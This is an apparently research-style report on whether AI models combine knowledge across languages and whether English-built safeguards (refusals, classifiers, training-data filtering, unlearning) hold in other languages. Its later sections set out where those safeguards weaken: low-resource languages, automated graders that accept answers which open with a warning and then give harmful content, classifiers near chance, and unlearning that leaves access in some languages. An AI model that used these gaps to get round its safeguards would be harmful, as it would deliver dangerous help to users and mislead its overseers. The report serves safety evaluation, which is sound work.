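Stealth aircraft are a well-known case of foreign-language science having military consequences. A Soviet publisher openly issued Pyotr Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), a book about how radio waves scatter off metal objects.

When a radio wave hits metal, it creates electric currents on the surface, and these currents send out the reflected wave that a radar picks up. The usual approximation treated each lit patch of the surface as part of an endless flat plate, and assumed that the shaded side carried no current. This worked poorly near edges. Ufimtsev wrote the current as a sum:

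j = j⁰ + j¹

Here j⁰ is the current on the imaginary flat plate, and j¹ is the extra current that bends and edges cause. He worked out the effect of j¹ on the reflected wave, without calculating j¹ directly, by comparing each edge with the edge of an endless wedge, for which physicists already had an exact solution. Adding up the pieces gave a good estimate of the reflection from a whole object, such as a disk or a cylinder.

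The US Air Force translated the book under a 1971 report number and approved the translation for unlimited public release. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* describes what followed, using the memoirs of Ben Rich, who ran the secret Skunk Works aircraft laboratory in California. Rich wrote that the Americans found the idea behind stealth "deep inside a long, dense technical paper" by Ufimtsev. William Perry, then head of research at the Pentagon, funded development, and by August 1979 the laboratory had tested an aircraft against American radar. The newspaper dates Ufimtsev's work to 1966, four years later than the translation does, so its other dates may also be unreliable.

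This required more than translation. The Air Force's version carries a notice that it adds no analysis or editorial comment. Someone who understood aircraft and radar still had to work out what the equations meant for the shape of a plane, and a large programme had to build and test one. Soviet designers could read the book without a translator, but Ufimtsev later said that the senior ones were "absolutely uninterested" in his theories.

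The case does not show how long the Americans would have taken without the book. Ufimtsev mentions in his introduction that other authors were publishing on similar problems at about the same time, and the foreword discusses a rival theory by Keller, an American mathematician, so American engineers might have reached a similar design by another route. The case is also famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the translated books that produced no useful result.

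The case is even weaker evidence about individuals or small groups, because a government with expert staff and a huge budget used the foreign idea, which came from a single book. People hope or fear that AI models could do the translator's work and part of the expert reader's, but an individual or small group would still lack the laboratory, the money and the test range.

### Translation as a government service

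The translation's opening pages also show part of how a state organised this work. Staff in the translation division of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, prepared the text under a numbered contract, gave it a serial number and attached a standard disclaimer. The National Technical Information Service in Virginia then supplied copies. These details suggest a routine service, though one document cannot show how many books the staff translated or how they chose them.

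Such programmes make it harder to estimate how much technical knowledge exists only outside English. A count by original language would list Ufimtsev's book as Russian, even though its theory was available in translation to anyone who could read English and knew to ask for it. If governments tended to translate the foreign work that their specialists thought most useful, the work left untranslated would be less valuable than its volume suggests. They could also have missed useful work, particularly where its use became clear only later.

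### The missing count

None of these studies counted hazardous material, and no public count of it was found. The results from conservation and medicine make it plausible that some useful technical knowledge is missing from English sources, but they don't show whether any of it is dangerous.

Publishing a count would itself be risky, because a useful count would have to break the total down by subject and language, which would show people where to look. Even a list of languages in which researchers found nothing would narrow the search. A bare total would be safer, but other researchers could not check it without seeing the documents behind it.

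Researchers could learn something from harmless subjects instead. They might take a hundred practical findings from old repair manuals in several other languages and ask specialists to look for each one in English. The share they could not find would measure how much is missing from English, at least for repairs. Recording how much each missing finding mattered would make the result more informative, since a hundred obscure details may be worth less than one that makes a repair possible.

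## Can AI models join knowledge learned in different languages?

A model can combine knowledge from different languages by recalling in one language a fact it learned in another during training, or by finding, translating and combining documents when someone asks a question. Current models are much better at combining foreign-language documents they already have than at finding such documents or recalling foreign-language facts.

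### Shared concepts inside a model

A model that stored each language separately could repeat a fact it learned in Japanese when using Japanese, but couldn't use it in English. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that English, French and Chinese share some features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that represent particular concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both language-specific and language-independent circuits (groups of features that work together). The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

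The same paper shows a model joining two facts internally. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". The researchers could see and alter the middle step. Shared concepts and this kind of joining make it plausible that a model could combine a fact learned in French with one learned in Chinese, but neither finding demonstrates it.

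*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found that shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language. This suggests that the shared concepts are not just English ones, even though English dominates most training data. The researchers could also change the language of an answer by altering a small set of features in the model's final layers, which suggests that the output language is determined late in the process.

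### Testing recall across languages

To test recall, researchers need facts that probably appeared in a model's training data in only one language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used gaps between Wikipedia editions to find such facts. For each of 12 languages, they sampled 100 articles that had no equivalent in the other 11. Each article had to have at least 200 characters and 100 views in 2023. A model wrote a question and answer from each article's opening sentences, and human annotators checked both.

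The annotators discarded questions about science or general knowledge and added any context a foreign reader would need. A question about the TV show *Survivor*, for example, had to specify the Israeli version. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages. Goldman and colleagues give the example of asking who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known on the German internet but hard to find elsewhere.

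The test has two scores. Overall success counts an item only if the model answers correctly in both the original language and the language being tested. The transfer score considers only the items that the model answered correctly in the original language, and gives the share it also answered correctly in the tested language. The two are related:

overall success = share correct in the original language × transfer score

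Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models tested, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. It therefore answered about 64% of items correctly in the original language, but got about a third of those wrong when the language changed. Its transfer score varied widely between language pairs, at 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian.

Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in its original language and asked the question in another. Overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could read a passage in one language and answer in another, so it scored low without the passage mainly because it failed to recall the information.

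The test assumes that a fact missing from a Wikipedia edition is also rare elsewhere in that language. If a model's training data included the fact in English from another website, the model could answer correctly in English without transferring knowledge from another language, but the answer would look like transfer. The test also excludes scientific facts, so the scores are weak evidence about technical knowledge, which often appears in several languages.

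### What newer models changed

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on 20 newer models. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is an adjusted score, which the paper introduces because the transfer score can exaggerate progress.

| Model | Correct in languages other than the original | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
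| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the language. It will correctly answer in English only half of the questions it got right in German, so its transfer score is 50%. If its reliability rises to 90% in every language, its transfer score also rises to 90%, even though there was never a gap between languages.

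Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in every language. For each question, they compared *s*, the success rate in the original language, with *t*, the average success rate in the others. They then fitted the line

t = m × s

and used the slope *m*, multiplied by 100 in the table, as the adjusted score. A score of 100 means no loss between languages. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash transferred knowledge only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of its apparent improvement came from answering more questions correctly in the first place.

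The adjusted score helps explain why models improve, but the raw percentage matters more for safety. A fact the model learned in another language is just as useful to someone asking in English whether the model has become better at transfer or has learned more. By the raw measure, the best model answered about 60% of questions correctly.

Transfer has improved more clearly in reasoning than in recall. Between older and newer models, the median adjusted score rose from 90 to 97 on school mathematics and from 75 to 93 on academic multiple-choice questions. For recall, the score rose from 65 to 75 when the researchers simply split the models by whether their training data ended before or after January 2025, but they found no clear improvement with their main method of grouping the models.

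### The script barrier

Much of the remaining recall gap seems to come from differences in script. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed five models' answers to ECLeKTic and another set of questions about local facts. After adjusting for the model, the source's language and how well the model could read the question's language, they found that models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the original source. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the question and source were in related languages, or even in the same language.

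A model may fail to connect a name with its spelling in another script, such as a Serbian monastery's name written in Latin letters. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied important names in their original form, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the others. The small gain suggests that names explain only part of the difficulty of joining knowledge across languages.

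Training two of the models to think more carefully about names also produced modest gains. This training was meant to change how they reasoned, not to teach them the missing facts, so some of those facts were already in the models. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) likewise treats part of the gap as stored knowledge that a model fails to retrieve. A low score on a recall test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

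The script barrier may matter less for general principles than for names. Bajpai and colleagues found an average adjusted score of 79 on ECLeKTic when the scripts matched and 62 when they differed, but almost no difference on mathematics or academic questions. Technical work needs both kinds of knowledge, and a model may apply the principles of springs equally well in any language but still fail to recall which spring fits a particular Japanese camera.

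### Removing facts to test transfer

ECLeKTic can only estimate which languages each fact appeared in within a model's training data. Oji, Braun and colleagues controlled this directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. A correct answer in Persian then had to come from the English training or from a guess.

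The researchers made guessing harder by offering plausible wrong answers, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Very few of the facts the model learned in English transferred. Facts about Persian subjects, which were much rarer in the English text, hardly transferred at all. Frequent mentions in English made transfer more likely but didn't guarantee it.

The model had 572 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is a poor estimate of what commercial models can do. The study is useful for its method, because the researchers knew what text the model was trained on, and outsiders who test a commercial model usually don't.

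### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Recalling a fact that some document states is easier than working out one that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could do the harder task. The researchers worried that developers might remove dangerous knowledge from training data but leave hints scattered across other documents. They tested the idea with harmless facts, including the identity of a city:

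1. They replaced the city's name with a meaningless label.
2. They trained a model further on short documents, each giving the distance between the unnamed city and a known one.
3. They asked the model which city it was, without showing it the documents again or letting it write out its reasoning.

A single distance from a known place fits any point on a circle, but several distances can identify one city. The model identified the city as Paris and used that knowledge to answer further questions. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could write out the mathematical rule connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex patterns.

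This early demonstration used models that are now old. In the later experiment, when Oji and colleagues deleted only the Persian sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its answer, the remaining text still gave the model some signal about the fact.

None of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* varied the language of the evidence. A multilingual version could give a model some of the distances in French, some in Korean and some in Hindi, then ask it in English to name the city. A control model would get the same distances in English only. The difference between the two models' success rates would show how much mixing languages reduced the ability to combine the distances.

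### Why documents matter more than memory

Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 60.5% of ECLeKTic questions asked in a language other than the original. If a task needed six such facts, as the camera repair described earlier does, and the chances of recalling each were independent, the model would recall all six about 5% of the time. At the 94.3% success rate that Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved when given the source passage, this would rise to about 70%. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different models and the chances are rarely independent in practice.

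Bajpai and colleagues call recall without search "of less practical significance because search is easily available". Tests of cross-lingual aggregation are therefore more informative when models have web access, as long as the models can find the right documents.

### Puzzles with clues in several languages

The closest public test of cross-lingual aggregation is *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the Chinese technology company Tencent. It contains 200 puzzles built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each puzzle has two to four clues, and removing any clue leaves more than one possible answer. The clues lead through people, places or things that the puzzle doesn't name, and no single language has names for all of them.

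In one puzzle, one clue leads to a church listed in the database in French, and another leads to a person listed in Serbian. Neither has an English name in the database. Both are connected to the town of Čelinac, and a model has to follow both clues to identify the town.

Ten models worked as agents that could search the web and read pages over many steps, with up to six hours for each question. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%. The puzzles were harmless, so refusals, which vary by language, are unlikely to explain the failures.

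Zeng and colleagues also examined the search records to see where each failed attempt went wrong. In 65.7% of the failures they could classify, the agent had not used all the languages it needed. Only 5.8% of failures came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. More often, the agent tried an unhelpful language or stopped after finding only some of the right ones. In another 32.3% of failures, the agent used the right languages but did not find the answer.

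These results show that strong agents can join clues across languages, at least when the answer is a name or another short fact. They don't show how much harder the mix of languages made the puzzles, because no version had all the clues in English. The language requirement also comes from names in a database. The researchers removed puzzles that simple single-language searches could solve, but an English page that those searches missed might still mention the church.

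### The same questions with translated documents

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, made the missing comparison. They took 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of supporting documents, then translated the documents while keeping the questions and answers in English. In one version, all the documents for a question were in the same language. In another, they scattered the documents at random across 12 languages, including English. Each question had about six documents, so its evidence in the second version usually spanned several languages.

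The researchers first made the agents search for the documents. They then gave three of the four agents all the supporting documents directly.

| Agent and task | Original English documents | One language per question | Documents scattered across 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searching | 64.7% | 42.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, searching | 38.1% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, given the documents | 94.7% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
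| Qwen3.6-35B, searching | 38.6% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, given the documents | 93.9% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

Translation greatly reduced accuracy when the agents had to search, but had a much smaller effect when they already had the documents. Overall, questions were no harder to answer when the evidence was scattered across languages than when it was all in one language. This is fairly strong evidence that models can combine documents in different languages once they have them, although some questions may not have needed every document.

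Most of the disadvantage of low-resource languages also came from the search. When Qwen3.6-35B had to search for documents, it answered 18.4% of questions correctly with documents in high-resource languages other than English and 10.9% with documents in low-resource ones. When it was given the documents, it answered 89.7% and 87.3% correctly.

Raising the effort setting did not remove the language gap. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS-20B answered about 15% of questions correctly with translated documents. It did equally well with English documents at its lowest setting, using less than a fourteenth as many searches. When documents were translated, all four agents also cited sources less accurately and were worse at judging whether their answers were right.

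Lu and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The collection was also fixed and consisted of translations. Documents originally written in another language may use unfamiliar terms or omit background that local readers take for granted, which could make them harder to find and understand.

### Translation errors

Poor translation could have caused some of these failures, so experts rated 200 translated documents in each of the 11 non-English languages for accuracy, fluency and completeness, on a scale of 1 to 5. Every language averaged above 4. The translations were therefore good enough for the test, but some errors may remain.

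These ratings are of little use for judging technical instructions, because a document can score well overall and still contain one wrong measurement. That error might not matter in a biography, but in a camera repair it could mean a spring that doesn't fit. A reader can often catch such an error by checking a second source, but the foreign document may be the only one.

### Preference for English or the user's language

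A model may also find a useful document in another language and then ignore it. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested this with documents that had the same content in different languages. When the question was in English, models preferred to cite the English versions. They often cited irrelevant English documents over relevant ones in other languages. The preference for English was stronger when the alternatives were in lower-resource languages.

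A system can favour some languages before the model reads any documents. Many systems use a reranker, a program that sorts search results and passes the ones it ranks highest to the model. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favoured English and the language of the question. For one reranker, documents in these languages made up around 60% of those selected.

However, a system may select English documents because they contain the answer. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) argues that much of the apparent preference for English comes from where correct evidence exists and which documents the search returns. This probably explains part of the pattern in ordinary use, but not the result in *Linguistic Nepotism*, where the content was the same in every language.

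### When sources disagree

Sources in different languages sometimes contradict each other. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where's Waldo?* using facts that appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English one. They chose facts newer than each model's training data and checked that the model couldn't already answer the questions. They then gave the model both articles and asked about the fact in each language.

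When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models answered about equally well in either language, while the three smaller ones were 12 to 18 percentage points less accurate when asked in English. When the researchers added a contradictory version of the fact to the English article, all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the original article than when it was in English. The preference remained when the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact.

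A foreign document is therefore more likely to help an English speaker by filling a gap than by correcting a mistake. If an English repair guide gives the wrong size for a spring and a Portuguese guide gives the right one, a model with both may give an English speaker the wrong size and a Portuguese speaker the right one.

The researchers created these conflicts artificially, and the articles gave the models little basis for preferring one answer over another. Ki and colleagues argue that a model should point out the disagreement. They also retrained the three smaller models, which reduced the gap from about 60 points to less than 5. But they had to tell the models which answer to prefer, and in a real dispute it's possible that nobody knows which answer is right.

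### How far the evidence goes

There is direct evidence that models can join knowledge from different languages when they use search, but it covers only harmless questions with short answers. For memory, studies show that models can recall single facts across languages and infer facts from scattered hints. The claim that they can combine hints learned in different languages is still an inference from those separate results.

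Models that search for documents struggle mainly to find the right ones, and this obstacle may be temporary. When GPT-OSS-120B received the documents in one language per question, its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 85.3%. Better search tools could therefore greatly improve cross-lingual aggregation even if the models stayed the same. If a developer measured this ability only once, with a weak search tool, the result could soon be outdated.

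The obstacle matters less for a specialist who already has the relevant foreign documents and needs the model only to read and combine them, which current models do well. A beginner who doesn't know what exists must rely on the model's search, which is much less reliable. None of these studies compared the models with people using a search engine and translation software, so they show what models can do but not how much uplift they provide.

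## Do safeguards built mainly in English work in other languages?

Safeguards built mainly in English usually still work in other languages, but less reliably on average, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the type of safeguard. Developers build most safeguards in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training rarely happens in other languages, and where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. The gap matters here because a model that can combine information from documents in several languages adds to the danger only if its safeguards let the result through.

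Developers have four main types to choose from, and each judges something different.

| Safeguard | What it judges | Public evidence on languages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The user's request, as the model itself interprets it | Tests in 6 to 23 languages |
| Classifiers | A request or an answer, which a separate model reads | Developers report coverage of up to 119 languages; an outside test covered 11 |
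| Filtered training data | Each document, before training | English only, in a detailed public study |
| Unlearning | A chosen set of facts, after training | Tests with mostly invented facts in up to 174 combinations of language and script |

### Testing refusals in ten languages

In an exercise led by Singapore, government institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. Two reports describe this single exercise. A short report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), came out in February 2025. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2025 and again in January 2026. Japan AISI, Japan's AI safety institute, lists the full report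 as the product of the second joint exercise.

The February report also describes more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts that the institutes ran to see whether language affected a model's hacking ability, but it gives no scores by language. The full report leaves out cybersecurity ability and concentrates on safeguards.

For the safeguard tests, the institutes took 699 English prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. People and translation software turned these into more than 6,000 prompts in nine languages, though some languages received only part of the set. The test then had three steps:

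1. The two models answered the prompts.
2. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not.
3. Human annotators graded the answers too, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the model.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but the report doesn't identify which was which. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though every language scored within about 10–15% of English. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

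These figures come from two old models, with one run per language and few annotators for most languages, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. The exercise's findings about grading are likely to stay relevant for longer.

### When the grader is wrong

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most studies use a model to grade them. In the joint exercise, the automated grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The highest figure was 18.9%, for Japanese, which has plenty of digital text, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages. That rate is larger than the difference between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

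The automated grader and the experts disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The grader often accepted these. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts reviewed them. A developer that used only the automated grader could have concluded that its safeguards worked about equally well in every language.

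Human graders also have difficulties. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Others found that a prompt was no longer harmful. For example, one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016.

Newer automated graders may do better. In their study of refusals in ten languages, Zhang and colleagues checked 300 automated grades by hand, and the human evaluators agreed on whether an answer was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. But the evaluators included native speakers of only three of the languages. For others, they relied on Google Translate, which could have hidden the sort of error that the joint exercise found.

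### Separating the causes of a failure

A raw failure rate doesn't reveal why a model failed. The request may be hard to refuse in any language, the model may be weak in that language, or the translation may be bad. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Their model is:

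probability of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, which describes the AI model, θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts that tendency for the language. In the second, which describes the task, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If most models handle a language well but fail on one request in it, the method attributes the failure to τ.

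Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it did explain some of the most extreme cases. In one translation, a request to hot-wire a car became a harmless request to warm one. Native speakers checked 945 translations and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. They also looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere. That sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

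The benchmark had problems in English too. An automated check rated 45 of its 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing that request makes a model look safe when the refusal is only unhelpful. Comparisons between languages are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because every language has the same flawed requests.

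Across ten repeats of each request, models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another. The joint exercise graded only one run per language, so it couldn't measure this.

The finding that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English was also fairly robust. On a second benchmark, which other researchers had translated by a different method, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern. Misunderstood questions did not explain the lower failure rates in other languages. In the one model family where misunderstanding seemed a possible explanation, correcting for it changed failure rates by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations, so the choice of model may matter at least as much as the choice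 of language.

Some older results are out of date. Translation weakened a 2023 model's refusals, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a 2026 replication that found developers had since largely fixed the problem.

Developers' own reports can be hard to interpret because they combine results across languages. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test with thousands of harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and gives a single answer rate of 0.00 for all six. If each language made up an equal share of the requests, the model could have answered 2% of them in one language and none in the others, and the combined rate of about 0.003 would round to 0.00.

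### Recognising harm and acting on it

Researchers disagree about why refusals weaken in other languages. A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the activity inside open-weight models.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models usually detect harmful requests even when they fail to refuse them. They tested three small models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, and used it to score requests in the other languages.

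The pattern still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models normally refuse.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar models and four African languages. They measured how far a model's internal activity shifts between safe and harmful requests in English, then checked how much of that shift appeared in the other languages. For almost every combination of model and language, less than 10% of the shift carried over, and for some the figure was negative. In one exception, about 27% carried over.

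The results conflict less than they seem to, because one study measures how well the signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones and the other measures its size. Suppose harmless requests score around 0 in both languages, while harmful ones score around 100 in English and 8 in another language. The signal in the other language is only 8% as large as in English, but it still separates the requests well if scores within each group vary by only a point or two. Oppong and colleagues themselves suggest that models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues found.

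The negative values are harder to reconcile, since they mean that harmful requests moved in the opposite direction from English ones. Differences in method may explain this. One study built its signal from ten languages and the other from English alone, and they used different requests, some of which native speakers had rewritten to suit the local culture. Running both studies' measurements on the same requests would help.

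Neither explanation accounts for models that fail most often in English, where the signal should be strongest. There may well be several causes. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found a persistent safety gap, which they attribute to uneven training text, too little human feedback from native speakers, tests that ignore local culture and poor transfer inside the model. If a model already detects the harm, a small adjustment might be enough to fix the problem, but a model that doesn't would probably need more safety training in that language.

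### Classifiers and their claimed coverage

A classifier can stop a request that the model itself would have answered. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, mention one open classifier that reports covering 17 languages and another that reports covering 119. But the data for such systems is largely machine-translated English safety examples.

One test compared five open systems, from a simple word list to two current multilingual classifiers, in eleven languages. It used public sets of hateful and harmless messages, many of which share words. For example, a swear word might appear in both an insult and a compliment. A system passed in a language if it separated the two kinds of message about as accurately as an individual native speaker. The systems failed in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

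More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in the other two, so the average improved while the gap between the best and worst languages grew. One system had its highest rates of both false alarms and missed harm in the same language. Making that system more or less cautious would only trade one error for the other. Two of the three authors work for a private company, Tuteliq. The test covers hate speech, which depends more on tone and local usage than technical questions do.

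An alternative is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one study of toxic language detection in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But the safeguard then depends on the translation, and another study in their review found that some harms change meaning when translated.

There is little public information on how well safeguards against weapons requests work in languages other than English. xAI says it runs filters for biological and chemical weapons requests on all its products, but doesn't say which languages the filters cover or how well they work in each.

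### What multilingual safety datasets contain

Developers need examples in each language to train and test refusals and classifiers. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French content. They assessed each language separately because a dataset can be good in one language and poor in another.

Claims about the datasets often proved weaker when checked. Some text that its creators described as native-written was actually translated from English. Creators often didn't report how far annotators agreed in the dataset's lowest-resource language, sometimes for the good reason that they wanted to limit people's exposure to abusive material. Several datasets that looked independent reused the same original texts. Two of the three languages had no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content.

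One project used the same translation and checking steps for Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili text comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, but some of the Hausa text fell below it.

Onuoha and colleagues warn that a dataset with 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred translated prompts for one of those languages, checked by one person. Even if a model refuses all of 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for rude language but less so for help with a weapon.

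### Filtering the training data

Refusals and classifiers leave the model's knowledge in place. Filtering tries to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to see whether this works for biology that could be misused. Their full filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for terms from a list of about 6,000 and keeps every document with fewer than two of them.
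2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it scores above a set threshold.

A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document the term list catches, or 8.4% of those in the main training phase. It cut the average score on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge from 39.7% to 29.9%, while the average on general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. The full filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with other safeguards.

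The term list errs on the side of removing too much. On one set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The second stage is meant to keep some of that harmless science from being removed.

The study provides little evidence about other languages, because its main training text was a collection of English web pages. The term list came from a set of scientific papers, and the researchers did not test the filter on documents in other languages. A developer using the method on multilingual text would probably need new term lists and labelled examples for each language, or a classifier shown to work in all of them. O'Brien and colleagues list the internet's many languages among the reasons filtering is difficult.

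How much an English-only filter would miss depends on how much knowledge exists only in other languages. If a fact also appears in English, the filter may remove the English version. That could make the fact harder to get from the model in English, because models are still unreliable at recalling in English what they learned in another language. The filter can't remove a fact that appears only in other languages, which is the case that matters most for cross-lingual aggregation.

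Filtering has a second limit, which also applies in English. The filtered models could still use sensitive information supplied in a document or through a search tool. Filtering reduces only what a model retains from training, so it does little to stop a model from combining supplied documents, which is where current models are strongest.

It is hard to know how far this applies to commercial models. At the time of the study, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how well it worked.

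### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, in which a developer adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on those documents. Researchers usually test unlearning by training a model on invented facts, such as the life stories of fictional authors, and then trying to remove some of them. Because the facts are new to the model, the researchers know which language it learned them in.

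Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested unlearning in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. One model trained on a set of facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about them. Unlearning the facts in English reduced that score by 90 points, while unlearning them in any of the other four languages reduced it by only 7 to 17 points.

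Before unlearning, the model scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages, so it had barely learned the facts in those languages. A low score afterward would therefore be weak evidence that unlearning had worked in them, and testers need to compare the scores from before and after.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 174 combinations of language and script. It compared each model with one that had never learned the facts, and counted removal as 100% when both assigned the same probability to the correct answers. The table shows average removal for three unlearning methods, each applied in a single language.

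| Method | Removal in the language treated | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

All three methods looked almost perfect in the language used for unlearning. In other languages, the results ranged from fairly good to poor, and every method left substantial access to the targeted knowledge in at least one language. A figure above 100% means that the model gave the correct answer a lower probability than a model that had never learned it did. This can be a sign that unlearning has damaged the model more widely.

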